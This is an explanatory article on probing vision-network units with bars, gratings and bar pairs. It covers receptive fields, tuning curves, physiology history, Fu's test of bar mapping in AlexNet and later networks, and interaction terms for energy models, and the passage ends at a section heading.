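# Probing the units of a vision network with controlled stimuli such as luminance gradients and pairs of bars

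## Units, receptive fields and tuning curves

Researchers can study a trained vision network one unit, or element, at a time by probing it with controlled stimuli. These are artificial images with a few known parameters, such as a white bar of a certain length, position and tilt on a grey background. A researcher shows the network one of these images, records the number that one unit outputs, then changes one parameter and records again. Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks, a family of image-recognition systems. Much of it concerns AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-classification contest by a wide margin.

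The method comes from physiology. Since the 1930s, physiologists have recorded from single neurons in eyes and brains while showing the animal spots, bars and edges. Researchers who probe networks use many of the same pictures and most of the same words, so they often describe a unit by comparing it to a neuron in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, or in V4, an intermediate one. It is harder to tell how much such a resemblance shows about what the unit encodes or what it does in the network. The answer depends on what a unit computes and on exactly what the physiologists measured.

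### What a unit computes

A unit in the first convolutional layer takes in the brightness values of a small patch of the image. It multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. That last step is rectification (engineers write ReLU, for rectified linear unit). In symbols, with pixel values x, weights w and bias b:

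response = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The array of weights is the unit's filter, or kernel. If the positive weights form a stripe with negative weights on either side, a bright line along the stripe produces a large weighted sum. If the weights also add up to zero, an evenly lit patch produces a sum of zero.

The layer applies each filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of responses called a feature map for each filter. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traces this design to the complaint that earlier artificial networks were too sensitive to where in the image a pattern fell. All the units in a map are copies of one another, so if a bar moves by exactly the distance from one unit to another, the second unit responds as the first did before. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one unit per filter, which means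 96 units for AlexNet's first layer.

Researchers usually pick the unit at the centre of the map, because copies near the edges differ. There the filter extends past the border of the image, and the network fills the gap with padding, normally zeros. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes another case where copies differ, in networks whose layers pass information along several parallel paths. If the paths are misaligned, neighbouring units can depend on different numbers of input values. In a toy example, one output depends on six input values and the next on five.

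After rectification, many networks add a pooling step. Max-pooling keeps only the largest response within each small neighbourhood of a feature map, so the output changes little when a pattern shifts slightly. The next layer applies its filters to the pooled maps instead of pixels, and the same steps repeat.

### A bar at four orientations

Take a filter three pixels wide and three high:

```
-1   2  -1
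-2   4  -2
-1   2  -1
```

The bias is −1. Pixel values are differences from a mid-grey background, so the background is 0 and a white bar is 1. The bar is three pixels long and passes through the centre of the filter, and only the weights under it contribute to the weighted sum.

| Orientation of bar | Weights under the bar | Sum | Response after bias and rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (0°) | −2, 4, −2 | 0 | 0 |
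| Oblique (45°) | −1, 4, −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Vertical (90°) | 2, 4, 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Oblique (135°) | −1, 4, −1 | 2 | 1 |

A tuning curve shows how a unit's response changes as one parameter varies and the others stay fixed. Plotting the four responses against orientation gives a tuning curve that peaks at vertical and falls to zero at horizontal. The unit's selectivity is the difference between its responses to different stimuli. The bias accounts for part of this selectivity, raising the vertical-to-oblique ratio from 4:1 in the raw sums to 7:1 in the final responses.

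The measured orientation preference can depend on the parameters held fixed, such as position. If all four bars move one pixel to the right, the vertical bar lies on the filter's negative flank, where it sums to −4 and gives no response. The oblique bars also give no response, and the horizontal bar, whose end now falls outside the filter, gives 1. A researcher who misplaced the stimulus by one pixel would therefore report a weak preference for horizontal.

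Pooling removes some of this fragility. If three such units sit side by side and the pooled output is the largest of their responses, a vertical bar centred on any of the three gives 7, and no other orientation gives more than 1. The pooled output is partly invariant to position, meaning that it keeps the same order of preference when position changes. Physiologists have long studied selectivity and invariance together. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) looked for the kind of stimulus that drove a nerve fibre hardest, and then for the aspect of it that mattered, so that changing everything else made little difference.

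A unit's preferred stimulus is the one that produces the largest response. Here that is the vertical bar, but only among the four stimuli tested. Fu points out that the best possible input for a first-layer unit is a copy of its filter, up to a positive scaling factor. An image with that pattern, a bright line with dark flanks, gives about 9.4 after the bias, compared with 7 for a bar of the same total contrast (the sum of squared pixel values). An experiment therefore identifies the preferred stimulus only among the images shown, and a unit that peaks for vertical bars may respond more to an untested image.

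### Which pixels count

Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that "receptive field" usually means the region of stimulus space that makes a neuron respond, but often also means the neuron's preferred stimulus. Using the term only for the region is simpler, though in a network that region also has two versions.

The theoretical receptive field contains every pixel that could affect the unit, given the wiring. Its width follows from two properties of each layer: the kernel size k, which is the width of the filter, and the stride s, which is the step by which the filter moves. For a network with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* derives

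width = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Three layers with kernels of size 3 and strides of 1 give a receptive field seven pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, the field is eleven pixels wide.

Those seven pixels do not influence the unit equally. Along one dimension, the number of routes from each pixel through the three layers to the unit is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, from edge to edge. In two dimensions, the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that this profile approaches a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve as layers are added. They call the region with a non-negligible impact the effective receptive field. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, whereas the theoretical field grows in direct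 proportion. Their formula for equal weights implies that twenty layers of size-3 kernels have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, of which the central 15 or so account for about 95 per cent of the influence.

The proof covers equal or random weights and makes simplifying assumptions about rectification. In simulations of untrained networks, Luo and colleagues found a growth exponent of 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. In some deep networks the effective field starts small and grows during training, so its exact extent in a trained network has to be measured. A large stimulus that fills the theoretical field may still fall mostly on pixels that hardly affect the unit.

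To measure impact, the same researchers computed the response derivative, which is how much the unit's output changes when each pixel changes by a tiny amount. Machine-learning texts call this the gradient, but vision researchers use that word for a luminance gradient, a gradual change in brightness across an image. *Visual receptors and retinal interaction* (Hartline, 1967), for example, describes moving a horseshoe crab's eye slowly across a "simple gradient of intensity". The response derivative is a property of the unit rather than the image, although in a rectified network it also depends on which image the network is processing. An experimenter can show a unit a luminance gradient and compute its response derivative for that image, so "gradient" on its own is best kept for the brightness of the image.

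### Spots, bars and edges

The physiologist Charles Sherrington coined the term "receptive field" in 1906 for the patch of skin that sets off a scratch reflex. Hartline applied the idea to vision in the 1930s. He teased apart the nerve strands on the surface of a frog's retina until only one active fibre remained, then shone light on the retina. Some fibres fired while the light was on, some fired when it went off, and some fired briefly when it came on and again when it went off. Some fibres also responded to slight movements of a small spot of light within their receptive field, which covered about a square millimetre of retina.

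Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, repeated the mapping in cats with a spot 0.2 millimetres across. A typical cell fired in response to light at the centre of its field, but responded to light in the surrounding ring only when it went off. Other cells had the reverse arrangement. Kuffler also found that the mapped area grew when he raised the spot from 5 to 50 to 500 times the threshold brightness, and shrank when he made the background brighter. He assumed that the set of receptors with a nervous pathway to the cell stayed fixed, and that only the part with a detectable effect changed. Sixty years later, engineers made much the same distinction between theoretical and effective receptive fields.

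David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set out to extend Kuffler's work to the cortex, but for about a month the cells did not respond to their spots. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recounts that a cell began to fire rapidly as they slid a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the ophthalmoscope, the instrument that cast their stimuli onto the cat's retina. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the dot, and it responded to that line only within a narrow range of orientations.

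Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, then ran the experiment that the worked example imitates. They centred a slit of light on a cell's receptive field and rotated it. The cell fired strongly when the slit was vertical and did not fire when it was horizontal, even though the horizontal slit still covered the central region, where light alone made the cell respond. They explained that the horizontal slit also covered flanking regions that inhibited the cell, so the effects cancelled, as in −2 + 4 − 2 = 0.

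Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel divided the cells into types in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962). They described simple cells as having separate excitatory and inhibitory regions. The effects of light add up within a region, opposite regions counteract each other, and a map made with small spots can be used to roughly predict the response to any other shape. They classed 233 of 303 cells as simple, though they had studied about half of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli and acknowledged that some might have turned out not to be simple. A first-layer unit in a vision network closely fits the description of a simple cell, with its filter as the map.

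The other 70 cells were complex. A complex cell also requires a line of a particular orientation, but the line can lie almost anywhere in the receptive field. Spots were nearly useless for mapping these cells. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size, and Hubel and Wiesel discovered only by trial and error that it responded to a thin horizontal slit. Widening the slit sharply reduced the response, whereas it should have increased the response if the cell were just adding up light. They proposed that a complex cell receives input from many simple cells that share an orientation and differ slightly in position, which is roughly how the three pooled units work.

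An end-stopped cell responds best to a line of limited length, and its response falls when the line extends further. Hubel and Wiesel counted 53 such cells among 272 in macaque monkeys (*Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex*, 1968). They suspected the true share was higher, because in the early experiments they had not known such cells existed and had not varied line length systematically. They first called these cells "hypercomplex" because they thought the cells formed the next stage after complex cells. The name fell out of favour after another physiologist found cells that showed the same fall-off with length but otherwise behaved like simple cells.

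Network designers used these findings directly. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, which alternated layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", named after simple and complex cells. These became the convolutional and pooling layers of later networks. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, concludes that built-in similarities are no evidence that a network computes as the visual system does, so the useful matches are the ones nobody engineered. The oriented filters that a first layer learns in training are therefore better evidence than a pooled unit's tolerance to small shifts, which is part of the design.

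### What a network allows that a brain does not

A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies somewhat, and many neurons fire with no stimulus, so physiologists have to repeat each stimulus and average the responses. A unit in a trained network with frozen weights gives the same value for the same image. The 1959 paper is based on 45 cells, each studied for two to nine hours, while a network can process as many images as the available computing power allows. Every unit in a network is also equally easy to record. Hubel and Wiesel found only 25 simple cells among their 272 from macaques, and thought the number misleadingly low because those cells are small and hard to isolate with an electrode.

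Barrett and colleagues add that the experimenter knows all the connections and every image the network was trained on, and can silence chosen units precisely. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, explain how to calculate the two kinds of receptive field and the projective field, which is the pattern of outgoing connections through which a unit affects later layers.

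Showing units bars and edges is still useful when every weight in the network is known. It is partly redundant in the first layer, where one can look at the filter, but a second-layer unit's inputs are rectified maps rather than pixels. One shortcut is to add up the first-layer filters in proportion to the second-layer weights and treat the sum as the unit's filter. Fu shows how this can mislead, using a second-layer unit in AlexNet that responds almost identically to a square and to the same square with its contrast reversed. Two of the unit's inputs come from first-layer filters with opposite contrast preferences, which tend to cancel when the filters are summed. In the network, rectification removes the negative half of each filter's response before the second layer combines them, so the inputs don't cancel and the unit responds to either square.

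## Finding what part of the image drives a unit

In deeper layers, the weights no longer show what a unit prefers, so a researcher has to search, much as a physiologist does after lowering an electrode into the brain. The researcher moves a simple stimulus around until the unit responds, works out how far the responsive region extends, and only then measures tuning. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) nicknamed this approach "artiphysiology", and they describe most of the steps in detail in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They showed AlexNet 362 plain shapes that physiologists had earlier shown to V4 neurons.

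### The steps of a probing experiment

The researcher first picks a layer and a point within it to read the unit's response. The weighted sum before rectification includes negative values, which show which stimuli suppress the unit. Neural firing rates have no direct equivalent of these values because they cannot fall below zero. The response after rectification is more like a firing rate, but more units then appear silent. Pospisil and colleagues found many units that responded to few or none of the shapes they tested, particularly at AlexNet's rectified stages.

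The background is part of the stimulus. Pospisil and colleagues drew white shapes on black and used the response to an empty black image as the baseline. This baseline can be nonzero because the unit and the units that feed it have biases. In the 2023 thesis on receptive-field mapping, Fu gave white a pixel value of 1 and black a value of −1, and drew white bars on black and black bars on white, so the background also drove the units. For coloured bars, Fu used a grey background of 0, which adds nothing to a first-layer weighted sum. A white bar on grey has half the contrast of a white bar on black, and Fu suggests that the grey background is why some units responded slightly less to the coloured set.

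To find the width of a receptive field, Pospisil and colleagues centred their shapes on the unit and then slid them left and right over a 100-pixel span, two pixels at a time. They recorded the longest unbroken run of positions at which at least one shape changed the response from baseline. That run is longer than the field because a wide shape overlaps the field even when its centre is just outside. For example, a 32-pixel shape overlaps a 60-pixel field at 91 positions. Subtracting the width of the largest shape and adding one corrects for this, which here gives 91 − 32 + 1 = 60.

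Pan, DeForge and Schwartz (2023), in *Generalizing biological surround suppression based on center surround similarity*, varied the size of the stimulus instead of its position. For each unit in AlexNet and in VGG16, a sixteen-layer network from 2014, they searched for the orientation and stripe spacing of the grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, that produced the strongest response. They then enlarged that grating from the middle outwards. They took the diameter at which the response reached 95 per cent of its peak as the edge of the unit's centre, and treated the rest of the theoretical receptive field as its surround. These terms come from physiology, where Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) describe how neurons in V1 have a primary excitatory region, the classical receptive field, and receive signals from beyond it that typically suppress them. The division is less clean in a network,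 where Pan and colleagues found some units that responded to stripes in the surround alone.

Once the researcher knows a unit's receptive field, the stimuli have to fit it. Physiologists usually scale their stimuli to each neuron. Pospisil and colleagues instead kept the largest shape at 32 pixels so that they could compare layers on identical images. Theoretical receptive fields in AlexNet's convolutional layers are 11 to 163 pixels across. The shapes overflowed the fields of the first layer, so the researchers excluded it. Overflow is a particular problem when the experiment depends on the whole shape. *Artiphysiology Tool Box* (Fu, 2021), the code for an earlier project, caps the size of the shapes that test for border ownership, a response to an edge that depends on which side of it the object lies. If the shape extends past the theoretical receptive field, the unit receives no information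 about which side is object and which is background, so any difference in its responses must have some other cause.

The researcher then sweeps the parameters. Testing every combination of values is thorough, but the number of images multiplies quickly. Pan and colleagues tuned the parameters in stages, which takes fewer images but makes each later measurement depend on the values fixed earlier.

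Researchers have to exclude some units from the analysis. In AlexNet, 13 per cent of units responded to none of the 362 shapes, and another 7 per cent responded to only one. Pospisil and colleagues measured this sparseness with kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few extreme responses account for most of the variation, and dropped every unit whose kurtosis fell outside the range they had seen in V4 neurons (2.9 to 42). Pan and colleagues dropped units whose responses varied by less than 0.001, and units whose centre filled less than 30 or more than 70 per cent of the theoretical receptive field. Fu's 2021 code excludes units for which mapping failed, units with an implausibly large or off-centre field, and units that respond much more weakly to bars than to photographs. Each rule is reasonable, but any percentage reported afterwards applies only to the units that remain.

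Last, the researcher reduces each tuning curve to an index. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, a study of orientation tuning in a newer family of networks called vision transformers, use one that is common in physiology:

OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

The formula treats the response r at each orientation θ as an arrow of length r pointing at angle 2θ, so that 0° and 180° count as the same orientation. It adds the arrows and divides the length of the resulting arrow by the sum of the individual lengths. The score is 1 if the unit responds at only one orientation and 0 if it responds equally at all of them. The unit in the earlier example, with responses of 0, 1, 7 and 1, scores 7/9, or 0.78. Because activations can be negative, Mohan and colleagues first subtract the lowest response from every response. As a result, a unit with responses of 100, 101, 107 and 101 also scores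 0.78, although orientation hardly affects its output.

An index also needs a comparison with chance. Mohan and colleagues pick whichever of five stripe spacings gives each unit its highest index, so an untuned unit has five chances to look selective. To account for this, they shuffle the orientation labels many times and pick the best of the five spacings for the shuffled data too. Averaging can also create a false peak. Researchers often shift every unit's curve so that its best orientation sits at 0° before averaging. Pan and colleagues point out that this produces a peak even from random noise, and their untrained networks showed one too.

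### Errors from a misplaced stimulus

A misplaced stimulus can give a false result that looks orderly. For example, a unit might have weights of −1, −1, 2, 2, 2, −1 and −1 along a line, and no bias. A researcher shows it a white bar and widens the bar, once centred on the field and once two pixels to the side.

| Width of bar (pixels) | Response, bar centred | Response, bar two pixels off |
|---|---|---|
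| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 |

The centred bar correctly shows an excitatory centre three pixels wide with a suppressive surround. The misplaced bar produces no response when it is three pixels wide but does at seven, so the surround appears to excite the unit. A researcher who relies on the peak of the curve would conclude that the centre is seven pixels wide. According to Fu, physiologists face the same problem, because whether a neuron's surround seems to suppress or facilitate can depend on how the experimenter determined the size of the field.

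False direction preferences arise in a similar way. Fu quotes a 1964 warning by Horace Barlow and colleagues that experimenters can easily mistake a cell for a direction-selective one if they test movement before mapping its field. *Center-surround interactions underlie bipolar cell motion sensitivity in the mouse retina* explains how this can happen in one type of retinal cell, which has an excitatory centre and a slower inhibitory surround. When a stimulus moves outwards, it excites the centre before the inhibition builds up. When it moves inwards, it reaches the surround first, and the delayed inhibition coincides with the excitation and weakens the response. A cell tested only on the right-hand side of its field will therefore seem to prefer rightward motion, and one tested only on the left will seem to prefer leftward motion. AlexNet and its successors process still images, so they have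 no direction preference, but they are open to the orientation error in the earlier worked example. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* reports that the edge of the window in which a grating appears strongly affects the orientation preference that researchers measure in human visual cortex.

Measured invariance can fall at the border of the field because a shift may push part of each shape outside. The unit then receives clipped shapes, and the order of its responses may change even though it would have stayed the same for whole ones. Pospisil and colleagues therefore computed their invariance index only over positions where every shape fitted inside the field. They also gave more weight to positions with strong responses, because a simple average of correlations would count a position where the unit barely responds as much as the centre.

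### Fu's test of bar mapping

All of this depends on first locating the receptive field. Physiologists cannot easily check how well they have located a neuron's field, because they have no independent record of where it lies. A network can provide that record, and Fu's thesis used it to test whether stimulating with bars locates the field correctly. The thesis covers AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18, a 2015 network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer and add it back in later.

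Fu showed each unit tested 33,984 black and white bars. The bars came in four lengths, from 3/32 to 24/32 of the width of the unit's theoretical receptive field, with three ratios of width to length, eight orientations and two contrasts. Their positions covered the whole of that field, with shorter bars packed more densely. Fu left out the earliest layers because their fields, at 21 pixels or less, were too small for recognisable bars.

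To turn the responses into a map, Fu ranked the bars and kept those that gave more than half of the unit's maximum response. Fu drew each of these bars in white on a blank canvas, even if the original was black, with a brightness proportional to the response, and summed them to make the map. Because every bar is white, the map outlines where the unit is sensitive but contains no information about contrast. A typical map contained hundreds of bars, and some contained thousands. If a unit gave no positive response to any bar, its map was blank. Fu made a second map in the same way from the bars with the most negative responses, to show where stimuli suppress the unit.

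Fu lists several weaknesses inherent in the method. The whole bar goes into the map even if only one end of it drives the unit, which can make the receptive field look too large. Summing overlapping bars also assumes that their effects add linearly, which is unlikely in a network with so much rectification. More elaborate stimuli produced worse maps. When Fu tried 113,280 circular grating patches and the V4 shapes, the maps filled up with overlapping circles and pieces of shapes.

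### The reference maps

For comparison, Fu built reference maps from the network's internal workings. Fu first ran 50,000 photographs through the network and found the 100 image patches that produced the strongest response in each unit. Fu then used guided backpropagation, a variant of the response derivative, to find which pixels in those patches mattered.

A computer calculates the ordinary response derivative by working backwards from the unit to the pixels, one layer at a time. Rectification blocks the backward path wherever it set a value to zero in the forward pass, because a tiny change there would not affect the response. Guided backpropagation also blocks the path wherever the derivative itself is negative. This leaves only the paths that raise the response at every stage and makes the resulting picture much less noisy. Fu averaged over the colour channels, took absolute values,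 and averaged the pictures for the 100 patches into one map. Fu made a matching map of suppression from the patches with the most negative responses.

Fu calls these maps "ground truth", in quotation marks. The name is reasonable because the maps draw on weights and internal activity that no physiologist can see, so they give a standard that does not depend on bars. They are still estimates, though, because they describe the unit's behaviour for 100 particular patches, and different photographs could give a different map. Fu also finds no clear justification for discarding negative derivatives, and warns that doing so may make the field look too small.

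Fu therefore checked the maps by occlusion, which needs no derivatives. Fu moved a square of random noise, a tenth as wide as the theoretical receptive field, across each patch in steps of half the square's width, and recorded how much the response changed at each position. The occlusion map does not separate excitation from suppression, because the response can fall both when the noise covers an important region and when it lands where the unit prefers a blank. The sum of the two guided-backpropagation maps agreed almost perfectly with the occlusion map.

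This is good evidence that guided backpropagation found the right region for the chosen photographs, but weaker evidence that the region is the unit's field for all images, because both methods started from the same patches. Fu also measured the agreement with a correlation coefficient, which the thesis shows elsewhere overstates agreement between maps of this kind.

### Measuring agreement between maps

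Correlation can overstate how well two maps agree because most of each map is black. Suppose two maps have 100 pixels each, with ten bright pixels in each map and only three in common. The correlation across all 100 pixels is +0.22, which suggests the maps agree slightly. Across the 17 pixels that are bright in at least one map, it is −0.70. The 83 pixels that are black in both maps account for the whole difference. These pixels show only that neither field extends into the corners, which would be true of almost any pair of maps. Fu tried removing the dark pixels and found that this distorted the comparison in a different way.

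A better measure is intersection over union, the area two fields share divided by the total area they cover. In the example it is 3/17, or 0.18. Black pixels do not affect it. However, it is zero for any two fields that do not overlap, whether they are one pixel apart or fifty. So Fu also compared the centres of the fields, mainly by fitting a two-dimensional bell curve to each map and keeping the units for which the curve explained more than 70 per cent of the variation.

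The bars worked well in AlexNet's second layer. Across the 151 of 192 units with a good fit, the horizontal centres from the bar maps and the reference maps had a correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.56 for the suppressive maps. Both correlations fell quickly in later layers, and vertical centres followed much the same pattern. Part of the fall is statistical, because the reference fields in deeper layers nearly all sit close to the middle, and when one set of numbers barely varies, even small errors in the other can greatly weaken the correlation. But the bar-map centres were widely scattered around the middle, so the errors were real. Overlap also peaked in AlexNet's second layer and declined afterwards, and it fell with depth in VGG16. Plain correlation between the maps showed no clear trend in AlexNet, as expected if growing areas of black were hiding the decline.

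ResNet18 was an exception, with overlap peaking at the sixth convolutional layer and the correlation between centres rising and falling from layer to layer. The numbering may explain some of this, because Fu counted the convolutional layers on skip connections as layers 8, 13 and 18, and these have smaller theoretical receptive fields than the layers on either side. From layer 16 onwards, most theoretical fields are larger than the image. Fu suspects that the skip connections also affect the fields in some other way but does not identify the cause.

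Fu set the cut-off at half the maximum response partly because cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.7 gave the best match with the reference maps in AlexNet. This choice gave the bar maps a small advantage, but their results in deeper layers were still poor.

### Why the bars failed

Unit 50 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, which Fu labels Conv3-50, illustrates one cause. Its reference map has a spot near the middle of the field, and the photographs that drive it most strongly have something magenta there. The map from black and white bars puts the field on the right instead. A researcher without the reference map could not tell from the bar map that this location was wrong.

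Fu then made a set of 135,936 bars in eight colours on a grey background. Magenta bars dominated the new map of Conv3-50, which put the field in the right place, though perhaps made it too small. The maps of several other units improved too, but the average results hardly changed, and overlap in AlexNet and VGG16 still fell with depth. Fu also scored each AlexNet unit's sensitivity to colour by swapping the red, green and blue channels of 1,000 photographs and measuring how much the response varied. The score did not predict how well black and white bars mapped the unit.

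A more general cause is that bars drive these units weakly. Fu divided each unit's response to its best bar by its average response to its ten best photographs. For black and white bars in AlexNet, this ratio was mostly below a half, and no unit responded more to its best bar, coloured or not, than to its best photograph. When the strongest bar has so little effect, the bars that pass the cut-off may match only a minor part of what the unit responds to, and their positions are a poor guide to where the rest lies.

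The size of the shortfall depends on the comparison. Fu set the best bar against the best patches from 50,000 photographs, searched at every position. Pospisil and colleagues compared their 362 shapes with 362 photographs picked at random, and found that in AlexNet's convolutional layers the shapes produced about as wide a range of responses as the photographs, or a wider one. So simple stimuli can drive these layers about as well as an ordinary photograph does, but they fall well short of the photographs that suit a unit best. (Whether that disqualifies simple stimuli is a long-running dispute.)

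One listener objected that a trained physiologist might do better than an automatic procedure. In response, Fu built a web page where anyone can move a bar over a unit's field, listen to simulated spikes, outline the field by hand and compare the outline with the reference map. The thesis gives no results from the page, so the objection remains unanswered.

### Vision transformers

All these networks are convolutional, but many current vision models are not. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It then passes the tokens through a series of blocks, and in each block an operation called attention lets every token take in information from every other token. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) reports that for an image with 49 patches, every token in a standard vision transformer attends to all 49.

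The theoretical receptive field is therefore the whole image from the first block onwards, so researchers can no longer use it to set the size of the stimuli or the area to search. The effective receptive field can still be much smaller. *VisionHOPE* (2026) measures it in several networks by averaging response derivatives over 50,000 images. Two blocks into DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, the influence on the central tokens was still fairly concentrated around the centre of the image, judging by eye. Averaging also hides differences between images. A transformer computes its attention afresh for each image, so a unit's field can change with the stimulus, and a field measured on photographs may not be the right one for a bar on a grey background.

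Training also affects the size of a unit's field. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained small transformers of four to six layers on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before birth. They used response derivatives to estimate the fields of central units in each layer. Fields were about the same size in every layer before training, but afterward they grew from layer to layer, and the growth was greater in networks trained on more images. A convolutional network's wiring guarantees that theoretical fields grow with depth, but in these transformers the growth came from training, so a researcher has to map the fields again for each trained model.

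Testing only the central unit can also mislead in a transformer. The same weights apply to every token, but each token also carries information about its position, which can affect how units respond. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) identifies features in early layers that respond mainly at particular rows, columns or patches. A researcher who tested such a feature only at the centre might record it as silent. The paper also describes curve detectors in the second layer, each of which responds consistently to curves at one angle. The size of a shift matters too, because moving a bar by exactly one patch gives the next token the same pixels, whereas moving it by half a patch changes how the bar is divided between tokens.

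What to count as a unit is less obvious. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) treats each number in each token as one "neuron". With 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, that gives 151,296 candidates, of which the researchers kept 2,000, favouring those with high maximum activations. Mohan and colleagues compare three options. The first is a single number in the token as it passes between blocks, but the network could mix these numbers differently and compute the same thing, so no single number has a special status. The second is a unit inside the block's small feed-forward network, where a nonlinear step that resembles rectification makes the individual unit meaningful. The third, which they rely on most, is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes each token as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set.

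They showed each model 720 gratings: 36 orientations, five stripe spacings and four phases (positions of the stripes within the pattern). Each grating faded out towards its edges. They averaged each unit's responses over all the patches and then combined the four phases into one value. Averaging over patches removes the need to find a receptive field, so a misplaced stimulus matters much less, but the result doesn't show where in the image the unit responds. Combining the phases also hides the difference between a unit that responds only to a stripe in one exact place, like a simple cell, and one that responds to a stripe anywhere, like a complex cell.

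Patch size also limits how fine the stripes can be. Mohan and colleagues used at most six cycles across the image for a model with 16-pixel patches, to avoid false patterns from sampling the image patch by patch. A token can encode detail within its own patch, which these gratings do not test.

Within those limits, they found many orientation-selective units in the early and middle layers of five kinds of vision transformer, and fewer in most of the deepest layers. The selective units were mostly about as sharply tuned as neurons in V1. Training method mattered more than model size. An orientation code lasted well past the middle layers in DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels, but collapsed within the first tenth of AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input. The count of selective units warrants some caution because the shuffling test detects any smooth, repeatable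 dependence on orientation, however slight. The comparison with an untrained network is more informative. In one large model, training raised the number of selective units in the early and middle layers and lowered it in the deep ones.

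## Bars and pairs of bars

After locating a unit's receptive field, a researcher can use bars to find what the unit responds to most strongly within it. A bar has a position, an orientation, a width, a length and a polarity (brighter or darker than the background). Varying one of these at a time gives a tuning curve for each. The position curve is especially informative for a linear unit, whose response is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The researcher can use a thin bar to measure the total weight at each position, then use those weights to predict the response to any pattern of parallel bars.

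Testing a nonlinear unit with one bar at a time does not show how the effects of different positions combine. To measure that, a researcher has to show two bars together. Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst (1978), in *Receptive Field Organization of Complex Cells in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, flashed thin bars at nine positions across the receptive field of a complex cell. The cell responded briefly to a bright bar at every position, and about as well to a dark one. One could not have predicted from these responses that complex cells respond weakly to wide bars, as Hubel and Wiesel had found.

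### The interaction term

A bar-pair test needs four images: the first bar alone, the second bar alone, both bars, and a blank background. The interaction term combines the four responses:

I = R(1,2) − R(1) − R(2) + R(blank)

The interaction is zero if the effects of the two bars add. For example, a linear unit with weights w₁ and w₂ under the bars and a bias b gives w₁ + w₂ + b for the pair, w₁ + b and w₂ + b for the single bars, and b for the blank. Subtracting both single-bar responses from the pair response and adding the blank response gives zero. Without the blank response, the result would be −b, and any unit with a nonzero baseline would seem to have an interaction. The weights cancel, so the interaction is zero whether the bars reinforce or counteract each other.

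Now suppose that the unit squares its weighted sum. Let x be 1 for a bright bar, −1 for a dark bar and 0 for no bar. The response is

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The first two terms on the right are the responses to the single bars, and the third, 2w₁w₂x₁x₂, is the interaction. Single bars cannot distinguish a unit with weights of 1 and 1 from a unit with weights of 1 and −1, because each bright bar alone gives a response of 1 in both. The pair of bright bars gives 4 in the first unit, an interaction of 2, and 0 in the second, an interaction of −2.

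The standard model of a complex cell, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen proposed in 1985 as part of a theory of motion perception, adds two squared filters together. Both filters are striped, and the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other. The sum is called an energy unit. If the stripes repeat every P pixels, the filters' weights at position x can be written as cos(2πx/P) and sin(2πx/P). A single bar gives cos² + sin², which is 1 at every position. For two bright bars a distance d apart, the interaction terms of the two filters add up to

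I = 2 cos(2πd/P)

The positions have dropped out, leaving only the separation.

| Separation | Each bar alone | Two bright bars | Interaction | One bright, one dark | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| P/4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| P/2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3P/4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

At a separation of 0, two bright bars merge into one bar of double contrast, and a bright and a dark bar cancel, leaving a blank image. In a more realistic unit, the stripes fade towards the edge of the field, so the interaction also weakens as the bars move outwards. The single-bar map of an energy unit therefore looks like a featureless patch, while the responses to pairs of bars show the stripes.

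### A threshold can look like a pair detector

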